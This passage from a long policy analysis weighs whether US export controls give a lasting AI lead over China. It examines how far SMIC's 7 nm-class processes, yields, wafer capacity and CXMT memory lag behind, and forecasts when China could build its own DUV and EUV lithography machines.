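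For the lead to be decisive, more computing power has to produce better AI, better AI has to give a country power over others, and that power has to outlast the arrival of good Chinese chips. Most of the evidence so far is about the first of these steps, and it is mixed. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project still considered 12% a reasonable guess for China's share of the world's computing power. China had apparently not pooled its chips as the scenario predicted, which should have left its best lab further behind. Yet one general index of ability put Chinese models only about four months behind. The group suspects that the index understates the gap, because China did not seem to have a match for Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose release Anthropic restricted in April. Even so, a large advantage in chips had so far produced a lead of months.

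Nobody has evidence on whether an early advantage survives once the follower has the chips. The Chinese government may not see a race to one decisive moment. Kyle Chan (2026), a Brookings fellow, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. If he is right, China may be less likely to start a crash programme, but the United States could still gain a lasting advantage by reaching AGI first.

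### Which comes first

In the March 2026 interview with Dylan Patel, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked what happens if transformative AI arrives in 2035, which he called "not that long in the grand scheme of things". He complained that people in San Francisco think in weeks and people elsewhere don't think about AGI at all. Dylan Patel wouldn't forecast that far out, but he saw no reason why China shouldn't catch up if AI developed slowly enough. Dwarkesh Patel summed this up as the US winning if transformative AI comes soon and China winning if it takes longer.

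Dylan Patel agreed, but he didn't think the United States needed AGI to win, because money was already compounding. Anthropic added $4 billion of annual revenue in January 2026 and $6 billion in February. He estimated that its revenue, then about $20 billion a year, depended on roughly $50 billion of equipment, and that American companies would invest nearly $1 trillion in data centres that year. If these investments pay well, companies can borrow and build more, the US economy grows faster, and Chinese labs fall further behind because they haven't built on that scale. Distillation also gets harder as AI companies stop showing customers each step of a model's reasoning and sell only the finished work. If the returns are poor, the United States will have spent a fortune for little gain, while China will have built a complete supply chain at home and can outproduce the United States.

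This qualification matters because it replaces a date that nobody can observe with a rate of return that investors can measure. But a rate of return is little help in predicting 2035. The AI Futures Project noted in its mid-2026 update that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, and expected that growth to slow soon. Profits made at home also would not stop China from building its own chip industry.

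The AI Futures Project accepted in 2025 that if the takeoff comes only in the 2030s, China will be in a strong position, in electricity as well as chips. The International Center for Law & Economics records that Patel had made much the same point in early 2025, when he said that the restrictions would help China win in the long term unless AI did something big in the short term. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, reasoning from long timelines, would let American companies sell finished chips to China, to avoid creating competitors for them, and would tighten the controls on chipmaking machines.

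Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* explains why a long contest might favour China. China has vast production capacity, and its protected home market gives Chinese producers enough demand to cut costs and pay for research. Rhodium doubts that the United States can match this alone, but thinks a coalition that pooled its demand and production could. Harithas's account suggests the opposite, since he expects China's patchwork of chips to fail just when models become largest. "Long timelines, China wins" therefore holds only if China has learned to make good chips in huge numbers by then, which would take some years. In the scenarios that Rhodium published in December 2026, the United States still has at least three times China's computing power in 2030, even if controls are loosened and China succeeds in expanding its chip production.

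The two sides disagree less about China's progress than their rhetoric suggests. The ten-year Chinese plan that Astral Codex Ten describes points to the mid-2030s, between the AI Futures Project's estimates for weak and strict enforcement. In March 2026 Dylan Patel was optimistic about Chinese chipmaking machines over the next five to ten years, roughly the same period. Their forecasts for AI differ much more. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading lab would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. Ding, by contrast, expects the effects of AI to spread over decades.

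If decisive AI arrives in 2028, China won't have enough of its own chips in time under any of these forecasts, but it probably will if decisive AI arrives after 2040. If it arrives between those dates, the outcome depends on how well the United States and its allies enforce the controls, and on whether the controls slow China down at all.

### Where the sides part

People on all sides can accept the same arithmetic and still disagree about these matters of fact:

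1. **How far behind are Chinese chip factories today?** Huang's "nanoseconds" and the Council on Foreign Relations' picture of a foundry stuck at 7 nm can't both be right. The answer may also differ for density, yield and volume.
2. **How soon can Chinese firms build their own lithography machines?** A working EUV machine in a laboratory is not enough, because a fab needs many that run reliably.
3. **How much computing power does a lag cost?** Kumar thinks numbers and cheap electricity can make up for weaker chips, which his critics doubt.
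4. **Have earlier latecomers closed gaps like this one?** Earlier newcomers to chipmaking are a closer comparison than the British textile machines that Del Sozzo and colleagues cite.
5. **Do export controls lengthen the gap or shorten it?** Huang argues that tighter controls would speed up China's drive for self-reliance. Anthropic points out that Beijing began its big chip programmes before the controls.
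6. **When will decisive AI arrive, if it does, and does an early lead grow or fade?** Amodei fears that it grows as AI helps to build AI. The AI Futures Project also thinks that rivals copy each other's methods quickly, which would shrink it.
7. **Which military uses need the newest chips?** Anthropic expects armed forces to put new AI abilities into the field within weeks. If older chips can run those systems, a lead in chipmaking gives less military advantage than it seems to.

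## How far behind Chinese chip factories are

SMIC's densest process, launched in late 2025, packs transistors about as tightly as one that TSMC brought into volume production five years earlier, in 2020. Yet people who follow the industry closely estimate the lag at anywhere from three years to more than ten. Most of them agree on the facts but disagree about what to compare.

### Three, five or ten years

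The lowest estimate of the gap comes from finished phone chips. In 2024 Hiroharu Shimizu, head of the Tokyo teardown company TechanaLye, compared two Huawei processors for a Nikkei article that KrASIA republished. SMIC made the Kirin 9010 at 7 nm for a phone released that April, and TSMC made the Kirin 9000 at 5 nm for a 2021 phone. The two performed about equally, but SMIC's chip was larger, at 118.4 square millimetres compared with 107.8. Judging only by the performance of shipped chips, Shimizu concluded that SMIC was approaching a level three years behind TSMC.

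That comparison makes SMIC look closer to TSMC than it was. TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in late 2020, so the Kirin 9000 was at least three and a half years old. SMIC's process at the time fitted roughly 93 million transistors into a square millimetre, against about 138 million for TSMC's 5 nm process. So SMIC's chip had room for about a quarter fewer transistors, despite being 10% larger. Huawei's designers made up much of the difference, but that doesn't make SMIC's factory more advanced.

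By launch date, SMIC was about five years behind TSMC at 7 nm. *Semiconductors*, a survey by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, compares TSMC's introduction of 7 nm in 2018 with SMIC's 7 nm phone chip in 2023. But SMIC had shipped a small 7 nm chip for bitcoin mining in 2021, and the gap is three years if that chip counts as its first.

Bloomberg also put the gap at about five years in May 2026, in Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026), but didn't explain how it got the number. In the same article, Huawei promises to make 1.4 nm chips by 2031, three years after TSMC. Huawei plans to reach that label by stacking layers of older transistors, so the promise doesn't mean its manufacturing will be only three years behind.

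Wu Cheng-wen, the head of Taiwan's National Science Council, rejected the three-year estimate before the island's legislature in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan National Science Council believes China is 10 years behind TSMC* reports that Wu thought the gap might exceed ten years, because TSMC was moving to 2 nm while SMIC could barely make 7 nm. TSMC itself took a little over seven years to get from 7 nm to 2 nm, so ten years is a guess about how long a follower without EUV machines would take to do the same. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, gave a similar estimate in December 2024, telling the Dutch newspaper NRC that the ban on EUV sales would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West. Fouquet sells EUV machines, but he is also better placed than most to know how hard they are to replace.

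| Date | Who | Estimate | What it compares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Hiroharu Shimizu, TechanaLye | approaching 3 years | Performance of finished phone chips |
| 2024 | Wu Cheng-wen, Taiwan's science minister | possibly more than 10 years | The nodes each side can make, 2 nm against 7 nm |
| December 2024 | Christophe Fouquet, ASML | 10–15 years | Access to EUV machines |
| 2026 | MERICS | about 5 years | Launch dates of 7 nm |
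| May 2026 | Bloomberg, in Fortune | about 5 years | What each side can produce; no method given |

The two largest figures are partly forecasts, closer to estimates of how long Chinese factories would take to catch up. The others show how far behind the factories were when the lag was measured.

### SMIC's three 7 nm processes

SMIC doesn't use the usual node names for its most advanced processes. Engineers outside the company call its first 7 nm-class process N+1 and the next two N+2 and N+3. SMIC used N+1 for a 2021 cryptocurrency-mining chip. It used N+2 for the Kirin 9000S, which put Huawei back into high-end phones in August 2023, and then for two more generations of phone chips. N+3 appeared in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, which powers Huawei's Mate 80 phones. In the same years, TSMC went from 5 nm to 3 nm and then to 2 nm.

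SMIC introduced no new node in 2026. Huawei launched its next flagship phone on 1 October (Chu, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*). *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi) reports that the video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory cut open the chip in the top model, revealing two pieces of silicon bonded together, one made on N+3 and the other on N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes.

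The Council on Foreign Relations' description of SMIC as stuck at 7 nm is about right, but the company has made some progress. Between its N+2 and N+3 processes, SMIC cut the area of its basic circuit cells by 18%, which raises density by about 22%.

### Inside the Kirin 9030

The most detailed public evidence on N+3 comes from Ahmad and Wagner's *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, published by SemiAnalysis in June 2026. Their laboratory used an electron microscope to photograph thin slices of a Kirin 9030 Pro and, for comparison, a MediaTek Helio G99, a cheap phone chip that TSMC makes on N6, an improved version of its 7 nm process. TSMC uses EUV for some layers of N6, and SMIC cannot use it, so comparing the two chips shows fairly directly what a fab can do with and without EUV. The measurements come from a handful of cuts, and individual figures could be off by a nanometre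 or so.

Ahmad and Wagner estimated the density of SMIC's N+3 at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6. The fins, the thin upright walls of silicon that carry current through the transistors, are taller and narrower on the SMIC chip. Fins of this shape are hard to make but give better control of the current. SMIC also puts the electrical contact for each transistor's gate directly above the transistor, while TSMC puts it to one side on N6. SMIC's placement saves space but makes the process more delicate.

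Headlines focused on the metal pitch, the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next. It is 32.5 nm in the lowest layer of wiring on SMIC's N+3 process, compared with 36 nm in the laptop chips Intel was then selling on 18A, its newest process. By that measure, SMIC was about 10% ahead of Intel.

Density works differently. Ahmad and Wagner used a standard formula, the Bohr metric, which averages two common circuits: 60% of the weight goes to a small logic gate with four transistors and 40% to a flip-flop, a larger circuit that stores one bit. Both come in cells of the same height. If the gate is three gate pitches wide (the gate pitch is the distance between neighbouring transistor gates) and the flip-flop, with 32 transistors, is 19 wide, the formula reduces to:

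density = 1,474,000 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)

The widths used here reproduce Ahmad and Wagner's published densities. N+3 has a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 228 nm, which gives 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. N6 has the same gate pitch and a cell height of 240 nm, which gives 107.7 million.

Metal pitch affects density only through the cell height, since a cell has to be tall enough for the wires that cross it. N6 fits four wires, about 40 nm apart, between the power lines at the top and bottom of the cell, taking up about 160 nm. N+3 fits five wires, 32.5 nm apart, taking up about 163 nm. SMIC used its finer wiring to add a fifth wire to each cell, which gives designers more freedom in making connections but left the cell hardly any smaller.

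Intel's 18A can use more widely spaced wiring because it supplies power from the back of the wafer, which leaves the front free for signals. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* adds that 18A has a newer type of transistor, in which the gate surrounds the channel on all sides. SMIC's N+3 is 38% less dense than the densest version of 18A, which puts that version at roughly 184 million transistors per square millimetre. The research group Epoch AI puts TSMC's N3P, the process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips, at about 224 million, almost exactly twice the density of N+3.

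The fine pitch also costs SMIC more than it would cost Intel or TSMC. At 32.5 nm, SMIC needs multipatterning that turns each printed line into four, while the lowest wiring in TSMC's N6 needs only two. The trenches that hold SMIC's finest wires narrow towards the bottom much more than those in the layers above, which Ahmad and Wagner saw as a sign of difficulty.

TechInsights, a Canadian company that also takes chips apart, reached a compatible conclusion six months earlier. Its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process in the Kirin 9030 as SMIC's N+3 and called it "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. TechInsights' later *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, which reconstructs the full sequence of manufacturing steps, repeats the finding. Ahmad and Wagner's numbers put the chip's transistor density about 18% below that of 5 nm, which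 they put at roughly 138 million transistors per square millimetre. Many reports had predicted that the Kirin 9030 would be a 5 nm chip.

The finished chip's graphics processor slightly beats the Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1, a flagship from 2022, which puts it about three years behind. Its fastest general-purpose core is further behind. The equivalent core in Apple's M1, which went on sale in 2020, is 57% faster at the same power of about 4.5 watts. One of Apple's current low-power cores does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing only 1 watt. Some of this gap comes from Huawei's design and some from SMIC's process, and a teardown can't fully separate them. A reasonable estimate of the lag based on this phone could be three years or more than five.

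### Yield and cost

Huawei sells only the chips that work, so a teardown can't show how many the fab discarded. Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights expected N+3 to face significant yield problems because its wires are so close together, according to Tom's Hardware. SMIC doesn't publish yields by process, and the public figures are weak. In 2025 an online tipster put the yield of SMIC's supposed 5 nm process at 60–70%, but others immediately disputed the claim, as Sohail acknowledged in *SMIC's Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range*.

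A single yield percentage would mean little anyway, because yield depends on the size of the chip. In an example from Epoch AI, a fab has a 70% yield on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres, which corresponds to about 0.26 fatal defects per square centimetre if defects are scattered randomly. The same fab would get only 12% on a chip of 800 square millimetres. The table extends the calculation to the sizes of Huawei's AI chips and compares the results with those of a mature process that has 0.1 defects per square centimetre.

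| Piece of silicon | Mature process (0.1 defects per cm²) | Assumed SMIC process (0.26) | Wafers SMIC needs for each one the mature fab needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phone chip, 137 mm² | 87% | 70% | 1.2 |
| Half of an Ascend 950, about 400 mm² | 67% | 35% | 1.9 |
| Half of an Ascend 910C, about 665 mm² | 51% | 18% | 2.9 |
| Near the maximum size, 800 mm² | 45% | 12% | 3.6 |

The 70% is an assumption, and the real figure may be better or worse, but at any defect rate the largest chips are the most likely to be faulty. Huawei seems to have designed around this. Its 2025 AI chip, the Ascend 910C, combined two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them reportedly made by TSMC. Its 2026 chip, the 950, depends much more on SMIC and uses two pieces of about 400 square millimetres. On the table's assumptions, the smaller size yields about twice as much working silicon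 per wafer.

Yield is one half of the cost of a good chip:

cost per good chip = cost of a wafer ÷ (chips per wafer × yield)

Wafers also cost more at SMIC because they need extra passes through the lithography machines. If those passes raised the cost of a wafer by 50%, an illustrative figure, a working 400-square-millimetre chip would cost almost three times as much as on a mature process. Stokel-Walker reports that experts think further steps without EUV are unlikely to be economical because of the cost of bigger chips, lower yields and longer production.

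SMIC is profitable at the moment because its customers have nowhere else to go. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's revenue passed $3 billion for the first time, its net profit nearly tripled to $479 million, and it told customers to expect higher prices. Its fabs were 93.7% full. SMIC earns much of its money on older chips, so the results don't prove that N+3 is profitable. They do show that SMIC can pass high costs on to Huawei and other Chinese buyers without having to stop production.

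### How many wafers

Published figures conflict most on the number of wafers. In February 2026, Nikkei's sources put China's output of chips at 7 nm and 5 nm performance levels below 20,000 wafers a month, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). They said China aimed for 100,000 within one to two years, and some described a plan to add another 500,000 by 2030. A forecast reprinted by 3DTested puts the advanced capacity of SMIC alone at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

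Part of the difference may come from definitions, since the industry often counts 14 nm as advanced, and a fab's capacity exceeds its output while it is still installing machines and raising yields. TrendForce reports that SMIC's total capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.059 million older eight-inch wafers a month, which equals about 470,000 modern 300-millimetre wafers. Depending on the count, the most advanced chips would then take up between 4% and 10% of that capacity.

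TSMC is heading for 100,000 wafers a month on its newest 2 nm process alone, according to TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026). If China meets its target on time, it will make as many wafers at 7 nm and 5 nm combined, but each will have far fewer transistors.

Chinese chip designers are already short of manufacturing capacity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider this a more immediate constraint than their ability to design chips. The government is trying to add capacity. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the rival foundry group Hua Hong, on Beijing's instructions and against SMIC's own commercial interest. This would increase output without shortening the lag, since both companies would be using the same processes.

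### Memory

China's memory makers are growing faster than its foundries. China's share of the world DRAM market rose from 0.6% to 5% in four years, mostly because of CXMT, according to MERICS. In the third quarter of 2026, CXMT's revenue was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), seven times as much as a year earlier and more than five times SMIC's, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. CXMT's chief executive credited new capacity, better yields and higher prices during a worldwide DRAM shortage. Because prices rose, revenue growth overstates how fast the company's technology is improving.

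In the phones that Ahmad and Wagner took apart, some of the top models contained memory from Samsung and others from CXMT. CXMT's chips stored about as much data per square millimetre as the generation that other manufacturers call 1z. Samsung's were from the next generation, 1a, which it has shipped in volume since 2022. CXMT was thus at least three years behind Samsung in ordinary memory in late 2025, though its chips were good enough for a flagship phone.

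HBM, the stacked memory that AI chips need, is harder to make because a maker has to thin the chips, stack eight or more of them and connect them through thousands of vertical wires. One bad layer can spoil the whole stack. DIGITIMES reported in October 2025 that CXMT had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei and planned mass production in 2026, and that analysts put the company three to four years behind the leaders. By spring the plan was slipping, according to Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. CXMT had aimed to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026 but had not yet placed orders for mass production.

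CXMT then seems to have moved on to the next version anyway, starting risk production of HBM3E, according to a report in The Information that Notebookcheck's *China's CXMT makes important brakthrough to produce HBM3E memory chips* summarises. SK Hynix had started mass production of HBM3E in 2024, which suggests a lag of two years. But The Investor describes CXMT's output as small-volume, and the lag in volume production keeps growing until CXMT reaches volume. By then the Korean firms were producing HBM4 and sending customers samples of its successor.

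Epoch AI, using SemiAnalysis' estimates, expects CXMT to go from making 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. If that forecast holds, China could catch up in memory before it does in other parts of the chip industry. CXMT can buy or build much of what it needs, because the memory generations it is now working on rely far less on EUV than the leading processors do.

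### Has the lag shrunk?

Launch dates can settle this for processors, as long as each SMIC process is set against the TSMC process of similar density.

| Comparable processes | TSMC in volume | SMIC in volume | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 nm and SMIC's 14 nm | 2015 | late 2019 | about 4 years |
| 7 nm and N+1 | 2018 | 2021, small quantities | 3 years |
| 7 nm and N+2 | 2018 | 2023 | 5 years |
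| N6 and N+3 | late 2020 | late 2025 | 5 years |
| 5 nm and N+4 | 2020 | 2028, if Huawei's plans hold | 8 years |

The three-year lag for N+1 doesn't really count, since a niche chip for mining bitcoin is not volume production. Without that row, the lag grew from about four years to five and then stayed there. The last five-year figure understates how far behind SMIC was, because it compares N+3 with TSMC's N6, a cheaper variant of processes TSMC already had. TSMC's N7+, which was about as dense as N+3, went into production in 2019, six years before N+3.

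The last row is a forecast. Ahmad and Wagner worked out what SMIC could do next with its present machines. A process they call N+4, with a cell height of 198 nm and a gate pitch of 54 nm, would reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, matching the density of TSMC's 5 nm process. It would need quadruple patterning on more layers, and they expect it to take longer and cost more than N+3 did. Epoch AI thinks Huawei will first use it for AI chips in the Ascend 970, which Huawei plans for late 2028. A phone chip could come earlier, as it did with N+3. A phone launch in 2027 would make the lag seven years.

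Epoch AI also expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030. Because TSMC's density is growing more slowly than before, that constant ratio means a growing lag in years. From 5 nm in 2020 to N3P in 2024, TSMC's density grew by about 13% a year, a rate that doubles it in less than six years. The next step, from 2 nm to A14, adds close to 20% in about three years, or 6% a year, a rate that takes almost twelve years to double it. Each year of the lag, however, represents a smaller improvement than before.

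The time needed to close the gap depends on s, the number of years of the leader's progress that the follower covers in one year. SMIC took a little over two years to get from N+2 to N+3, a step that had taken TSMC between one and two and a half years, so s was between 0.5 and 1.1. From N+3 to N+4, s would be close to zero, because TSMC was already selling chips at both densities in 2020. At that pace, SMIC would not catch up without much better lithography machines.

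## How long China will need to build its own lithography machines

SMIC cannot buy better lithography machines abroad, so how soon it can close the gap depends on how quickly Chinese firms can build them. Chinese toolmakers are weakest in lithography. In 2025 Chinese fabs bought 35% of their equipment from domestic suppliers, according to industry-association figures in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The share passed 40% for etching and film deposition but reached only 18% for lithography, and most of those machines were for older chips or packaging.

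### What a copy has to match

An EUV machine fires its lasers at 60,000 tin droplets a second, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. The lasers flatten each droplet and then turn it into plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. Almost every material, including air, absorbs EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors have more than 100 precisely engineered layers.

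A moving table called the wafer stage carries the wafer through the light. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that the stage is precise to less than a nanometre and that its position is checked 20,000 times a second. Without that precision, the layers of a chip would not line up.

A weak light source makes the machine slow. Each wafer needs a certain amount of light, so:

time per wafer = E ÷ P + h

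Here P is the power of the light source in watts, E is the energy the source must emit to expose one wafer, and h is the time the machine spends loading and moving the wafer. At 250 watts, ASML's machines process 125 wafers an hour, or one every 29 seconds. With a 15-watt source, the same machine would process about 8 wafers an hour if h is zero and 11 if h is ten seconds.

Outside suppliers provide about 80% of what goes into ASML's machines, and a Chinese competitor can't simply hire them. ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV parts to anyone else, according to the AI Futures Project. ASML owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the mirrors, and that subsidiary works only for ASML. In 2013, ASML bought Cymer, which makes the light source.

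The machine also depends on other equipment and materials in the fab. A coater track spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, over the wafer before exposure and develops the pattern afterwards. Tokyo Electron of Japan had 89% of the market for these tracks in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. Chinese suppliers hold less than 1% of the market for the photoresist that immersion machines use.

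### ASML's 13 years from prototype to product

ASML started its EUV programme in 1997. Jos Benschop, who led it, at one point expected volume production by 2006. In *Making EUV*, Hofman (2022) quotes Benschop's 2019 admission that this forecast was 13 years off.

| Year | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 1997 | ASML starts its EUV programme |
| 2006 | ASML ships two prototypes to research institutes in Belgium and New York State |
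| 2008 | Researchers in New York State print the first full-size test chips |
| 2010 | ASML ships a pre-production machine to Samsung, with a light source of 1 watt |
| 2013 | ASML ships its first production machine |
| 2018 | The light source reaches 250 watts |
| 2019 | Samsung sells the first phones with EUV-made chips |
| 2020 | TSMC starts 5 nm production, and ASML ships its 100th EUV machine |

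The 2006 prototypes already worked. ASML (2006) announced that it had met its main targets for printing full-size patterns and aligning one layer with another, but the prototypes' xenon light sources were weak. That October, ASML told analysts that a tin source of about 180 watts would allow more than 100 wafers an hour, according to Semiconductor Digest's *ASML takes first EUV preproduction tool order* (2006). Reaching that level took until about 2018.

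Chipmakers also needed time to learn how to use the machines. Benschop says it took them one or two nodes, because the masks, the photoresist and the design software had to change, and each change affected the others. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to help pay for the research and took stakes in ASML.

ASML is the only company to have built EUV machines that made money for both itself and its customers. Its Japanese rivals, Canon and Nikon, never managed this. Forecasts for China based only on ASML's success therefore probably give dates that are too early.

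### A forecast from ASML's dates

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project and The Substrate jointly published an analysis applying this history to China. Its first milestone is large-scale commercial production of 7 nm chips with domestic immersion DUV machines, and its second is the same for chips of 5 nm or better with domestic EUV machines. The two groups estimated the date of each milestone in two ways.

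One method counts from the start of China's effort. For EUV, it adds the 23 years the industry took to reach 5 nm production, which gives 2038 if the effort began with the Made in China 2025 plan of 2015, or 2044 if it began in earnest in 2021, after Huawei had lost access to TSMC. For immersion DUV, the forecasters counted from 2002, when the state-backed lithography firm SMEE was founded, and from 2011, when it made its first DUV machine of any kind.

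The other method matches the best Chinese machine to an ASML machine of similar quality and adds the time ASML needed from there. For EUV, the forecasters judged a 2025 Chinese prototype comparable to ASML's prototypes of 2006 to 2008, which were 12 to 14 years away from 5 nm production. For immersion DUV, they compared a 28 nm prototype from Yuliangsheng, a Huawei-linked start-up, with ASML's machines of 2007. Eight years later, ASML released a machine that could make 7 nm chips, and three years after that, TSMC was making such chips in volume.

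| Machine | Counting from the start of China's effort | Counting from China's 2025 prototypes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm chips | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV for 5 nm chips | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

The midpoints of the ranges in the table are about 2035 for immersion DUV and 2038 to 2041 for EUV. The ranges reflect uncertainty about where to start counting, but every date assumes that Chinese engineers will move at ASML's speed. If they moved 1.5 times as fast from the 2025 prototypes, immersion machines would arrive between 2030 and 2032, and EUV machines in 2033 or 2034. They would have to work 2.4 to 2.8 times as fast as ASML did to produce commercial EUV machines by 2030.

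China will probably develop EUV machines somewhat faster than ASML did. It knows which route worked and can skip the years ASML spent trying to make EUV light from xenon. It has also hired former ASML employees, and members of the state EUV project said in 2025 that their prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without them. Chinese hackers have broken into ASML several times. About 100 recent graduates take foreign components apart to learn how to copy them.

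A lack of money is unlikely to hold China back. The third round of its national chip fund has $48 billion to invest, and lithography is one of its explicit targets. ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026). AI could help China by writing control software and replacing some physical experiments with simulations. But ASML has the same tools, and it expects AI to cut one simulation of its light source from 24 hours to seconds. AI could therefore help China reach ASML's old milestones sooner without necessarily narrowing the gap between them.

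The main reason to expect delay is that lithography machines improve only when fabs use them. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times, speaking of Chinese lithography machines, that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". A fab that can use an ASML machine gets more chips per hour and fewer faulty ones, so it has little reason to work through the early problems of a Chinese one. Beijing has since changed this incentive by requiring new fab capacity to get at least half its equipment from domestic suppliers from the end of 2025. But SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT are less experienced partners than TSMC, Samsung and Intel were for ASML. When yields are low, engineers also find it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or some other step spoiled a wafer.

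### Domestic immersion machines

A month after the forecast, Potkin (2026) reported for Reuters that China had begun mass production of immersion DUV machines. Reuters' source identified the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023 that had absorbed teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. The company planned to build about five machines in 2026 and about twenty in 2027. Two days later, *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported that it had delivered the first five.

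ASML ships about 130 immersion machines a year, so five machines is about 4% of its output. Aishengna hopes to build twenty in 2027, which would equal about 12% of ASML's capacity if ASML raises it by 30% that year as planned. Chinese fabs imported about 45 DUV machines a year from 2021 to 2024, more than twice Aishengna's goal for 2027.

Nobody has published the new machines' speed or accuracy. They reportedly print 28 nm features in one exposure and could reach 7 nm through multipatterning. Many critical parts still come from Japan, according to Tom's Hardware, and supplier delays are holding output to five machines this year. Aishengna's machine needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's, Reuters' source said. *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) quotes Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser, on how hard it is to build machines that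 run "24 hours, seven days a week, for an entire year".

This news is broadly in line with the AI Futures Project's forecast, which already expected China to have a machine in 2027 roughly equal to one that ASML began shipping in 2009. ASML's 7 nm-capable machine came six years after that one, and TSMC's 7 nm production came nine years after it. Adding those intervals to 2027 gives 2033 and 2036, the same dates as in the forecast. Aishengna started building machines in series a little before Yuliangsheng's reported target of 2027, which might bring those dates forward by a year if the machines pass their tests.

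Chinese lithography machines could be useful well before they can print the finest layers of a 7 nm chip. Every chip has many less demanding layers, and each one that a Chinese machine prints frees time on an imported machine for harder work. Chinese machines would also give the country's fabs a fallback if foreign governments stopped ASML from servicing the machines it has already sold, as a bill before the US Congress would do.

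In September 2026, the Swiss bank UBS published a more optimistic forecast for immersion machines, with high-volume production in two to five years, or between 2028 and 2031, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The AI Futures Project forecasts 2032 to 2038, but much of the difference is probably because its forecast is for volume production of 7 nm chips, while UBS's is for immersion machines in general. UBS also relied partly on Chinese patents for light sources and lasers, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. Patents are some evidence of how much research a country is doing, but they can't show whether a machine will run reliably for a year.

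### The EUV prototype and the light source

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine early that year. Former ASML engineers working under fake names built it using parts from older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). Huawei coordinates the network of companies and institutes behind it. The prototype could make EUV light but had not produced a working chip, and Chinese teams were still struggling to copy the optics, according to StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors*. As of August 2026 it had yet to expose a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware. Beijing wants it to produce working chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

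These details make the earliest date in the EUV forecast look optimistic. The AI Futures Project got 2037 by treating the 2025 prototype as equivalent to ASML's 2008 machine, but ASML's machine had already printed test chips. If the Shenzhen team meets its 2028 target and then moves at ASML's speed, it will reach commercial 5 nm production in 2040.

Salvaged parts can also make a prototype look more advanced than the industry behind it. A laboratory can build one machine from second-hand components, but building fifty a year requires suppliers who can keep making every part.

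In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts the source three to five years from mass production. EconoTimes points out that this estimate covers only the light source. Langdao's product page also doesn't state where the company measured the 15-watt output, which matters because a source loses much of its light before the beam reaches the rest of the machine.

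Even if the full 15 watts arrived where the machine needs it, output would be tiny. At the 8 to 11 wafers an hour calculated earlier, one machine running without a break could make 180 to 270 exposures a day. A 3 nm wafer needs about 20 EUV exposures, so the machine could finish 9 to 13 wafers a day, compared with 150 at 250 watts.

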